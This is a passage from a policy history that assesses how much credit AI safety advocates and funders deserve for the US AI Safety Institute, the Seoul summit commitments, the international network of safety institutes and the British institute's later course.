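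Between 2019 and 2023, Open Philanthropy and its main donors gave about $127 million to three organisations that supplied Washington with policy research and staff. This money is much easier to follow than anything in Britain, but most of the influence traced to it was on chip export controls, Congress and reporting rules for AI companies, and little of it involved NIST.

### The executive order and the institute's first year

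Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023) gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely and to extend its AI risk framework to generative models such as ChatGPT. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and write procedures for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. These instructions do not mention an institute, but the Commerce Department set one up to carry them out. The next day, when NIST (2023) invited outside organisations to join a research consortium, it described the institute as part of the response to the order.

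Separate reporting rules required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected it from theft and how it did in red-team tests. Biden based these rules on the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence, so they would have applied even without the institute.

Raimondo chose government insiders to run the new body. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* (February 2024) names Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. Kelly was a White House economic adviser who had worked on the order's provisions on competition, privacy and workers. Tabassi had led the work on NIST's risk framework. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024)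 lists five more leaders appointed on 16 April, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. That October, Araujo and colleagues put the staff at around a dozen, less than half the number on the UK institute's technical team alone in May.

The American institute was also slower to get access to unreleased models. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic would let it test major new models before and after release. By then the UK institute had been doing such tests for at least three months. In a national security memorandum of 24 October 2024, Biden made the US institute the companies' main government contact for testing, but the testing remained voluntary and he had only three months left in office.

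### Where Open Philanthropy's money went

Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023, about two weeks before the executive order, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* traced much of Open Philanthropy's American spending. The sums below come from that investigation, except the last, which comes from the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

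| Recipient | Money | Route into government | Closest documented link to the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank | $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019; $42 million in 2021 | Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan joined the White House in 2021 | None |
| RAND, a policy research institute | $5.5 million in April 2023 for AI risk; $10 million in May 2023 for biosecurity | Advice and drafting for the executive order | The order's tasks for NIST |
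| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Nearly $3 million in 2022; $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the couple's foundation | Fellows in Congress, federal departments and think tanks | Fellows in other parts of the Commerce Department |

Matheny, CSET's founding director, worked on technology and national security in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. He brought in Buchanan, who ran a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity. These details come from the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which draws on documents released under the Freedom of Information Act. The Examiner, a conservative outlet, presents the hiring as a possible conflict of interest because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

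The documents support a milder conclusion. Matheny hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers paid for his work in the White House. Open Philanthropy had funded nearly all of the think tank where he built his expertise, which is a less direct form of influence.

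The main policy the Examiner connects to Buchanan is the controls on selling advanced chips to China. As evidence that they served Anthropic, it cites a 2025 letter in which the company urged the Trump administration to keep them. But Buchanan had helped design the controls long before that letter, and officials worried about China had their own reasons to want them. The Examiner does not mention the institute.

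Matheny left the White House five months before ChatGPT came out, so he can't have founded the institute from there. Buchanan is a better candidate, because he was Biden's special adviser on AI in 2023, when officials were writing the executive order. He may well have helped decide what NIST would do. But no document released so far shows him proposing an institute, and he told the Examiner that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

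CSET's larger contribution may have been training people. Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded Horizon, had helped launch CSET and recruit its staff. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that the idea for the fellowships came from watching technical experts fail to break into policy work. Training people was about as good a way as a funder could find to have a community ready when an opportunity to shape policy arose, but there is rarely evidence linking this kind of preparation to a particular decision.

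### RAND and the text of the order

By 2023 Matheny was running RAND, and he could spend the two Open Philanthropy grants at his discretion. According to the Washington Examiner, he told staff at an internal meeting in October that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" that he expected from the White House the following week. Biden signed the order that month.

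Accounts agree that RAND helped with the order but differ on how much. A RAND spokesperson described its help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate's commerce committee, claimed a much larger role for RAND in a September 2024 letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited a later Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contains both the reporting rules and the tasks for NIST.

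Cruz was trying to show improper influence, and on this point he was repeating a journalist's findings. He added his own argument, that the order includes all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, made to a Senate panel in September 2023. Alstott had worked with Matheny in the White House. But he testified only about six weeks before Biden signed the order, so he could have been recommending measures he already knew the White House was preparing, perhaps with his colleagues' help. The match therefore doesn't show who thought of them.

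Alstott had also proposed licensing advanced AI systems. In April 2023 he sent the proposal to members of a philanthropic network and told them he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. Matheny publicly recommended licensing too. Biden's order required companies to report on their largest models, but not to get a licence to build them. A president may not have had the legal power to require one, so the omission reflects the limits of the order more than RAND's standing with the people who wrote it.

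This is the closest link between the grants and the institute. If RAND staff drafted the tasks for NIST, they helped create the work that the department founded the institute to do, but that doesn't show they suggested founding it. In December 2023, DailyAI (2023), a small news site, linked RAND to a letter in which the House science committee questioned how NIST was carrying out its AI work. The committee was concerned about what the institute might do next, so the letter isn't evidence about who proposed the institute.

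### The Horizon fellowships

Horizon gives people with technical backgrounds about ten weeks of training in how policy works, then pays for them to work for a year or two in a government office or think tank. Most of its fellows earned $105,000 a year, far less than AI companies pay. Politico found that by October 2023, more than a dozen AI fellows were working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators closest to the majority leader's plans for AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

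That is impressive access to Congress. But Congress did not create the institute, and the bills those senators were preparing are a separate story.

There is no evidence that a Horizon fellow worked in NIST when the Commerce Department was planning the institute. In a July 2024 letter to Raimondo, Cruz did complain that Moskovitz was paying fellows in AI roles at her department (Senate Commerce Committee 2024). His source was a New York Post article. The Washington Examiner also lists the department among Horizon's placements. But Commerce is a large department, and the one fellow there whose work the Examiner describes was at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. He studied how those controls could reduce risks from AI and biology.

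Horizon denied having an agenda. Zwetsloot said that it took no policy positions, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk, and let fellows and their hosts choose the fellows' work. But Politico found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also promised to value "ideological diversity". Some fellows have since published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. The programme probably made it easier for officials to hear the safety community's views without making every fellow an advocate for them.

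### Paul Christiano

Christiano is the one person who clearly connects the older safety community to the institute. Before he advised the British taskforce, he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers, at OpenAI. He also launched ARC Evals, a testing team that later became the independent organisation METR. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* describes his job as designing and running tests of frontier models, with a focus on "capabilities of national security concern".

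VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that some NIST employees were outraged by the possible appointment of Christiano. They feared that his ties to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, would damage the institute's objectivity. The report relied on anonymous sources, so the scale of the revolt is hard to judge. The same sources said that the choice came directly from Raimondo. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists replied that the order required work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, for which he called Christiano "extremely qualified".

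If the sources were right about Raimondo, she picked a leading safety researcher over the objections of her own agency. That would be good evidence that she valued the community's expertise by early 2024. But she had already announced the institute in November 2023, so the choice can't explain that decision.

Christiano was one of seven leaders. The others came from the White House, NIST, universities and elsewhere in the Commerce Department. They included Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist whose task was to bring in civil society, and Adam Russell, who had managed research programmes for the defence and intelligence agencies. Judging by the full list, effective altruists had not taken over the institute, although one of them held the post most directly concerned with testing.

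### What else could have produced the institute

NIST was already working on AI risk before ChatGPT. Congress told it in 2020 to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, and MeriTalk reported that the final version was due on 26 January 2023. NIST had also tested facial recognition software for years and published the results. British ministers had to build a technical team almost from nothing, whereas Biden could give new duties to an agency with relevant experience and a mandate from Congress. A president who wanted official guidance on chatbots would almost certainly have asked NIST for it. This makes the view that the shock of ChatGPT alone led to a safety institute more believable in the United States than in Britain.

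It is less obvious that NIST would have begun testing companies' unreleased models. The closest published forerunner of that idea is Anthropic's April 2023 memo, *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST*. Anthropic wanted Congress to give NIST's AI programmes $15 million more than in 2023 and 22 more staff. With the money, NIST could run a voluntary testbed for language models, similar to the one for facial recognition, where developers could find risks "prior to public deployment".

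The request was modest, since about half of the posts and $5 million of the money were already in NIST's own budget request. According to AI Business' *Google-backed Anthropic Calls for More Public Funding for AI Standards*, the 2024 budget plan gave NIST $1.6 billion, including just under $40 million for AI. In VentureBeat's *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the idea "doesn't require anything too wild".

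So a recognisable proposal for testing at NIST was circulating more than six months before Raimondo's announcement, as the policy-window account requires. Whether the safety community can claim credit for it depends on whether Anthropic counts as part of that community. Moskovitz had invested in the company, and Open Philanthropy's head of AI governance sat on its board. Clark had co-written the 2021 paper on government monitoring that the British white paper also cited. But Anthropic also had a commercial interest in official tests that would show customers its caution. The memo contains nothing about extinction or biological weapons, and any company with a good safety record could have signed it.

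In July 2023 the leading American AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, which Raimondo had helped to secure. They agreed to have outsiders test their models before release. Creating a government body to do some of that testing was then an obvious next step, and a commerce secretary was well placed to take it. The companies included Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which are not generally considered part of the safety community.

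National security officials may have been the most important alternative source of demand. Biden's order gave the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, the same 270 days to develop tools to test whether AI models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. It gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to assess how AI might help people make such weapons. Even without an institute at NIST, the government would have tested models for their usefulness to weapon makers. It would probably have done so in secret, in laboratories with little interest in whether a model might escape its operators' control.

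### Upstaging Britain

Sunak had announced what he called the world's first AI safety institute the week before Bletchley. Raimondo's announcement on the opening day of his summit drew some attention away from it, as did a speech Vice President Kamala Harris gave elsewhere. Anand Menon, a British think tank director, said in Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) that the United States "definitely cut across the summit", and he called the timing insensitive. Raimondo told delegates that countries had to cooperate on global problems but that "we will compete as nations".

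Both governments denied any quarrel. A British official said that Washington had told London about its plan months earlier and had meant the announcement to coincide with the summit. This account is believable, even though officials have reason to smooth over an embarrassment. Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute* reported that Raimondo promised a formal partnership with the British institute in the same speech, and such a promise is unlikely to have been improvised in a week.

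If the official was right, rivalry explains when and where the Americans announced their institute better than it explains why they decided to create one. They would have made that decision before Sunak announced his permanent institute, though probably after June, when his taskforce had already turned to safety research. They could still have taken the idea from the taskforce. Araujo and colleagues credit Britain with the model but don't say how it reached the United States.

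### Politico, Senator Cruz and the replies

The critics in Politico's reporting thought the network was focusing Washington on the wrong problem. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to existential danger would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the concern "speculative science fiction". Critics also argued that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected to the fellowships because people paid by a funder with a stake in the outcome were helping to write laws.

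Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that strict rules for frontier models would cost the richest companies the most and not affect smaller ones. He denied that money was the motive, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. RAND and CSET said that donors had no control over their findings.

The critics' main fear did not come true in the executive branch. Biden's order did not create a licensing system, and its eight principles cover workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy as well as safety. Kelly had worked on several of those provisions before she became the institute's director. Stretton's objection is stronger because it doesn't depend on what the fellows believed or whether they succeeded.

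Cruz criticized the same network from the other side. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, he announced letters to four agencies asking who was paying their AI staff. The order required more than 100 actions, and by April 2024 agencies had finished everything due on time while hiring only 150 people into AI roles, so he inferred that outsiders were doing the work. He named Christiano as an official with close ties to the big AI companies because Christiano had worked at OpenAI. By September he was calling the order's safety standards a plan to control speech. FedScoop reported that in November he asked the Justice Department whether GovAI had registered under the law on foreign influence.

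The charge of censorship has little basis in the tasks Biden gave NIST, which concern weapons, cyberattacks and the reliability of models. It also fits poorly with Politico's story, in which Raji and Venkatasubramanian thought safety advocates were crowding out the same work on bias that Cruz thought they were helping to smuggle in.

His point about transparency had more support. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) noted that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, had found in 2022 that the government lacked complete data on staff whom agencies borrow under the 1970 law. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had used the same law to fund people in science offices, so the practice was not limited to effective altruists. But the missing data also makes the institute harder to judge, because central records would not necessarily show whether an outside funder was paying someone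 at NIST in the summer of 2023.

Conservatives also attacked the institute's legal basis. National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024) objected that the institute's $10 million came from a fund for modernising government technology. The institute could not compel anyone to do anything, so "regulatory agency" is the wrong name for it. Its funding was a real weakness, however. In January 2025, *Policy Recommendations*, from the advocacy group ARI, was still urging Congress to grant NIST's request for $47.7 million for AI.

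### How much credit the American advocates deserve

The American network deserves some credit for the institute's existence, and the British one perhaps as much. If Britain had acted as it did but the safety community had had no grantees, fellows or former colleagues in Washington, the chance of an American institute for testing frontier models by the end of 2024 might have been about 75 percent. NIST would still have had its framework, Raimondo her commitments from the companies, and Biden a British institute to match. Without the safety community in either country, the chance might have been 45 percent, because the Americans would have had no example to follow and a NIST programme on generative AI could have met most of the demand. These figures are less certain than the British ones. In Britain a few people changed one taskforce's purpose within about eight weeks, whereas no comparable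 record shows when Raimondo's department decided on an institute or who proposed it.

American advocates had little effect on the timing. Sunak chose the date of the summit, and the White House finished its order in time for it. RAND's drafting may have saved the White House some weeks, but nobody has described the order as late or in danger before RAND got involved.

The text of the order is better evidence of advocates' influence on its content. Biden defined the models of concern to include any that could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Until NIST had written its guidance, companies also had to report the results of any tests they had run for "self-replication or propagation". This is the safety community's vocabulary, close to what its testers were using in Britain. RAND reportedly worked on the section with the reporting rules,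 but none of the accounts identifies which lines its staff wrote.

The definition also applied to NIST's guidance on red-teaming, so the institute's duties did reflect the concern with loss of control, though less prominently than in Britain. The order's examples for NIST's benchmarks were cybersecurity and biosecurity, and Christiano's job description was about national security. Officials with no ties to effective altruism could have written both. Advocates can reasonably claim credit for the wording on human control, but the work on weapons and cyberattacks would probably have gone ahead in some form without them.

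Staffing is harder to assess than in Britain, where Hogarth listed his researchers' previous employers, because the Commerce Department's announcements cover only the seven leaders. Fortune (2025) found that most of the staff were still on probation in February 2025, so much of the team had arrived recently. Christiano's appointment still mattered a good deal, because few people had run the kind of test he was there to design, and most of those who had were his former colleagues or worked for the companies whose models the institute was supposed to examine.

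## The Seoul summit and the international network

Britain and South Korea jointly hosted the second AI summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Ten countries and the EU agreed to build a network of AI safety institutes, and 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The company commitments draw more directly on safety advocates' ideas than any other international agreement from these years. Advocates had much less influence on the network, and most of its work has had little to do with catastrophic risk.

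### From the evaluators' idea to the Seoul text

In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris. In it the company would name thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and describe what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Samsung, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu, a Chinese company.

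The design came from the responsible scaling policies that ARC Evals, later METR, had promoted before Bletchley. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives the example of a developer whose model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer would need security good enough to prevent theft of the weights before it built anything more capable. METR credited Paul Christiano with much of the content and design, and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with the framing. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, recalled in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had worked with METR in 2023 to "develop and pitch the basic idea".

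The idea of responsible scaling had reached the British government by October 2023. METR's post, last revised on 26 October, cites a speech on it by Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary. On 27 October the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which lists nine practices for AI companies, starting with "responsible capability scaling". The table below follows the main elements from METR's post through this paper to the Seoul summit.

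| METR, September 2023 | British paper, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits: findings that would make it unsafe to go on | Risk thresholds set in advance | Thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable |
| Protections needed to contain the risk | Specific safeguards for each threshold | Safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds |
| Tests that catch early warning signs | Risk assessment before development and release, with continual monitoring | Risk assessment before release and, as appropriate, before and during training |
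| Readiness to pause | Preparations to pause | No development or release if risks stay above the thresholds |
| Accountability, including criticism by third parties | Internal governance and external verification | Internal governance, public transparency, and an account of outsiders' role |

Officials had taken six of the nine practices, such as outside testing, protection of model weights and labels for AI-generated content, from the promises that leading companies made at the White House in July 2023. Those promises were roughly what governments were asking of companies before they took up METR's idea, and none of them sets a level of risk at which a company has to stop. The Seoul text repeats much of the older list as general good practice. Its new parts, the thresholds and the promise not to build, came from the safety community.

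Ministers' wording on the second day was even closer to METR's. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), they recognised that models might evade human oversight through "manipulation and deception or autonomous replication and adaptation". The last four words are METR's term, and the UK institute had already echoed it in its first plans.

Someone else could have thought of thresholds. British officials noted that other industries routinely set criteria for acceptable risk, and a nuclear engineer might have suggested doing the same for AI. But the hosts also needed companies to sign. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks, and in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, OpenAI's Anna Makanju presented the commitments as a way to spread practices like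 her company's. The hosts could therefore ask the other 13 companies to follow these three leaders, which is much easier than getting all 16 to accept something an official has just invented.

### What the commitments were worth

*New voluntary commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summed up the deal at the time: "Basically the companies commit to make responsible scaling policies." The post called this nearly the best commitment available but doubted that anyone would check the policies. It said that most signatories employed nobody who tested for dangerous capabilities, and that a company could publish a meaningless policy without people noticing. It also lamented that the text ignored the risks of models that companies use only internally.

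There was already reason to doubt voluntary promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report from late April that three of four major developers had not yet given the UK institute the pre-release access they had agreed to at Bletchley.

The companies' promise to stop is stricter than the METR proposal it came from. METR had suggested an exception for a company that believed its competitors' work posed unacceptable risks and had exhausted other ways to prevent them. Such a company could keep scaling up as long as it admitted to its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. The companies in Seoul included no such exception, though they said their approaches might change and that they would explain any changes publicly.

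Anthropic revised its approach in early 2026, moving away from hard commitments. Karnofsky, who had joined full-time in January 2025, led the revision and defended that move. He wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal, and that he had never wanted responsible companies to slow down while others went ahead. He also thought he and METR had expected too much from tests. A company can spend a long time in a "grey zone" where it can neither show that the risk is low nor convince others that it is high.

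Karnofsky still credits the earlier policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. He is judging his own work for his employer, but he also lists what went wrong, including security effort that may have gone to the wrong problems. If he is right, such frameworks can change what a company does. But the promise in Seoul not to build a dangerous model looks weak, since one of the people who designed the idea doesn't think a company should keep such a promise if others don't.

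### Why other governments founded institutes

In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network" and praised efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes. They set no budget or deadline. Japan already had an institute by then, Canada had set aside C$50 million for one, and Singapore designated its Digital Trust Centre as its institute the month of the summit. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024, and France announced one early in 2025.

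These governments may have been imitating Britain, seeking a place in international talks, or responding to local advocates. Imitation should produce institutes that resemble the British one, even where founding them brings no diplomatic benefit. A government that mainly wants a place in the talks should act when a summit or a membership is at stake, and spend as little as possible. If local advocates made the difference, institutes should appear where campaigners were active, including in countries that had little else to gain.

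Japan is the clearest case of imitation, since Araujo and colleagues class its institute with the British one and trace it to the Bletchley process. But Japan had led the G7's work on AI in 2023, so it also had its own reasons to want a role. British ministers stressed imitation in their press release from Seoul, reprinted in TelecomTV's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, by describing the other countries' institutions as similar to Britain's. That description was flattering to Britain and only partly true, since the EU's office is a regulator.

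The wish for a seat explains the timing in several other countries. South Korea opened its institute six months after hosting a summit, and France announced one shortly before hosting the next. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) points out that the British and American institutes had by far the best access to information, because the leading AI companies were in their jurisdictions. Most other governments could learn more by joining a network than by testing models themselves. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but did not join the network separately. The European Commission took part for the EU, so the two countries had less need for their own institutes.

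Australia is a useful test of local advocacy because it joined the network without first founding an institute. Its leaders signed the statement in Seoul, and it became a founding member of the network in November 2024. It also contributed to a joint test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. It drew on researchers at CSIRO, the national science agency, for that test, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The government did not announce an Australian AI safety institute until November 2025.

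Australia had already been a member of the network for a year, so the wish for a seat can't explain its decision to create an institute. Imitation alone doesn't explain it well either, because the British model had been available for two years. Good Ancestors, an Australian policy charity with ties to effective altruism, had campaigned for an institute during that time and claims some of the credit. Its claim is more believable than a similar one would be in South Korea or France, where the government had an obvious diplomatic reason to act.

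The claim is still modest, because even in Australia local advocacy worked together with foreign example. The country held an election in May 2025, and the new ministers may have wanted an institute anyway. They may also have been embarrassed that Australia was so far behind its partners. Campaigners could exploit that embarrassment only because other governments had already founded institutes and Australia's own leaders had endorsed the idea in Seoul. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records their support for efforts to create or expand such institutes.

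### How credit passes back along the chain

To the extent that Japan copied Britain, the advocates behind the British institute also deserve some credit for the Japanese one. Their share is how much they raised the chance of the British institute, multiplied by how much the British institute raised the chance of the Japanese one.

If a British institute had a 25 percent chance of existing by the end of 2023 without the advocates, they added about 75 percentage points. If the British example then raised the chance of a Japanese institute by 40 points, the advocates contributed 0.75 × 0.40, or 30 points, in Japan. If South Korea had copied only Japan, and Japan's example had also raised the chance of a South Korean institute by 40 points, the advocates would have contributed 0.30 × 0.40, or 12 points, there.

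Advocates deserve much less credit with each step as the idea of a safety institute spreads from country to country, because ChatGPT had given each government its own reason to act. They would deserve more credit for South Korea's institute if it copied Britain directly. But by late 2024 South Korea could also have copied the United States, so it depended less on Britain in particular.

The advocates also deserve less credit for institutes founded later. Even without them, Britain would have had perhaps a two in three chance of an institute by the end of 2025. For a country that waited until then to copy Britain, the advocates' contribution would be only about 0.33 × 0.40, or 13 percentage points. In Australia's case, the British advocates probably deserved little of the credit by November 2025, and local campaigners correspondingly more.

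These small shares of credit can still add up, because several governments followed Britain. The British institute's advocates probably deserve some credit for the later institutes, but far less than full credit for each one. If some of those institutes wasted public money, the advocates also share a little of the blame.

### The network from San Francisco to San Diego

The network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, and the United States. Jackson (2024) reported in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* that the members agreed to cooperate on research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and helping more countries take part.

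The results had little to do with the Bletchley agenda. Members and several nonprofits announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, with fraud and sexual images of children among the main concerns. In their first joint test, the institutes examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, ability in several languages, and a tendency to make up information not found in the material it was told to use. They found that small differences in method could change the results. This was useful to know, but an institute with no interest in catastrophic risk could also have learned it.

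Secrecy is probably the main reason. Thurnherr recommends that the British and American institutes share their standards and testing software freely, but not the results of tests on unreleased models. Detailed test methods fall in between, because instructions for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities could help criminals as well as testers. A network of ten governments is therefore a poor place to discuss biological weapons. Britain and Canada, which have worked together on AI safety since May 2024, renewed their partnership in October 2026. Under the UK government's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will pass on sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

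In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a renewed focus on the science of testing, with Britain as coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) emphasizes the removal of "safety" from the name. The British and American institutes had dropped the word from their names earlier that year.

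No public record shows which member asked for the new name. The American centre hosted the meeting, and NIST later reported that the consensus there reflected many of the centre's efforts and that it would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. A group that wanted to keep the United States as a member had good reason to choose a name the Trump administration could accept. The new name also more accurately describes what the network had been doing from the start.

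By the time its members met again in Seoul in July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had completed its first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). All ten founding members still belonged. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AISI, explains that the guidance helps outside testers choose benchmarks, get the best performance out of a model and keep usable records. The members plan to work next on AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Testing guidance will not prevent a catastrophe by itself, but a government that wanted to enforce a threshold would need tests that other governments trusted.

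### Paris, New Delhi and Geneva

France shifted the focus of the summits at its February 2025 meeting, the AI Action Summit, which gave more attention to innovation, investment and public benefit than to safety. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the final declaration, but for nearly opposite reasons. The British government wanted more on national security and on how global governance would work in practice. Vice President JD Vance, who spoke for the United States, warned that too much regulation would kill the industry. Britain's refusal is therefore poor evidence that it had lost interest in the risks.

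India called its February 2026 summit in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit and emphasised development and access to the technology. Switzerland plans to host the next one in Geneva in 2027. The series has outlasted the Sunak and Biden governments. Even if advocates deserve credit for the subject of the first summit, they deserve little for how later hosts changed the focus.

Two products of the early summits stayed focused on severe risks. One was the company frameworks, which were due by the Paris summit regardless of the agenda France set. The update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies had joined the commitments by 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit.

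The other was the International AI Safety Report, which governments had agreed to support at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio's panel published an interim version just before the Seoul summit, a full edition in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. All three covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, alongside more familiar harms. Summit hosts could ignore the report's findings but could not easily rewrite them. The report probably kept its subject because its chair and remit stayed the same as the hosts changed.

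On 9 November 2026, a declaration made in Paris, outside the regular series of summits, brought catastrophic risk back into a diplomatic text. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026), nine governments and nine companies promised to work on common evaluations and on risks "including loss of control". The companies also promised to have ways to shut down their models, including during training. The signatories said they were building on the Seoul commitments, and they gave the renamed network a role in making test results comparable. Britain signed, but the United States did not. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak.

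By then AI was far more capable than in 2023, and governments hardly needed advocates to tell them it could be dangerous. But when they looked for something to agree on, they turned to the commitments and the network that already existed, as the policy-window account would predict.

### Credit on the five margins

Even without the safety community, companies would likely have made some kind of pledge in Seoul, perhaps with a two in three chance, because governments had already obtained voluntary promises at the White House and at Bletchley. The chance of a pledge with thresholds and a promise to stop would have been perhaps one in six. Once Britain and the United States had institutes, officials would almost certainly have linked them to similar bodies elsewhere, so advocates deserve credit for the network mostly because they helped create the institutes. The Atlantic Council notes that the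 network also built on earlier agreements between pairs of governments, which is how officials usually set up such networks.

Advocates had little influence on the summit's timing, since South Korea had agreed at Bletchley to host it within about six months. That was too little time to invent a new kind of company policy and persuade 16 companies to accept it, so it mattered that METR had published its version eight months before the summit.

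The advocates' claim to credit for the content of the company commitments is at least as strong as their claim to credit for the UK institute's loss-of-control tests, because the documents show each step. Their claim to the content of the network's work is weak, because bias, languages and record-keeping would have been natural subjects for any group of government testers.

The network draws on the staff of its members, so people from the safety community entered it through the national institutes. Christiano, for example, had advised the British taskforce and joined the US institute five weeks before companies signed commitments based largely on his design. His roles show how few people were doing this work, though they are not evidence that he helped negotiate the text.

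The network has lasted, though its name no longer includes the word "safety" and its purpose is narrower. The commitments are harder to judge. Governments still cite them, but Anthropic, the first company to adopt the kind of policy they call for, has loosened its own. Only five of the original 16 signatories (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI) signed the Paris declaration in November 2026, and Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI were among those that did not.

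## The British institute under later governments

Rishi Sunak lost the general election of July 2024, eight months after founding the UK institute. It has since passed to two Labour prime ministers, Keir Starmer and, from July 2026, Andy Burnham. Either could have closed it without asking Parliament, because it was only part of a government department.

A change of government can separately affect an institute's organisation, its original purpose and its influence over AI companies. A minister can give the same staff and budget a different job, or the institute can lose access to the models it is supposed to test even if its job stays the same. By December 2026 the UK institute was much larger than it had been under Sunak and still worked on loss of human control. Its influence over companies was less secure, and that September it was shut out of testing some of the most important new models.

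### Labour's promise of binding rules

Labour had promised to go further than the Conservatives. Its 2024 manifesto proposed "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After the election, ministers also planned an act of Parliament that would set out the institute's purpose and powers, so later ministers could not close it or change its job on their own authority.

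Even the people running the voluntary system did not think it would be enough. Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, welcomed the plan in *Our First Year* in November 2024. They called the change a critical step towards giving the institute "the power and independence" to make AI safer over the long term, and expected it to show developers how they should work with the institute.

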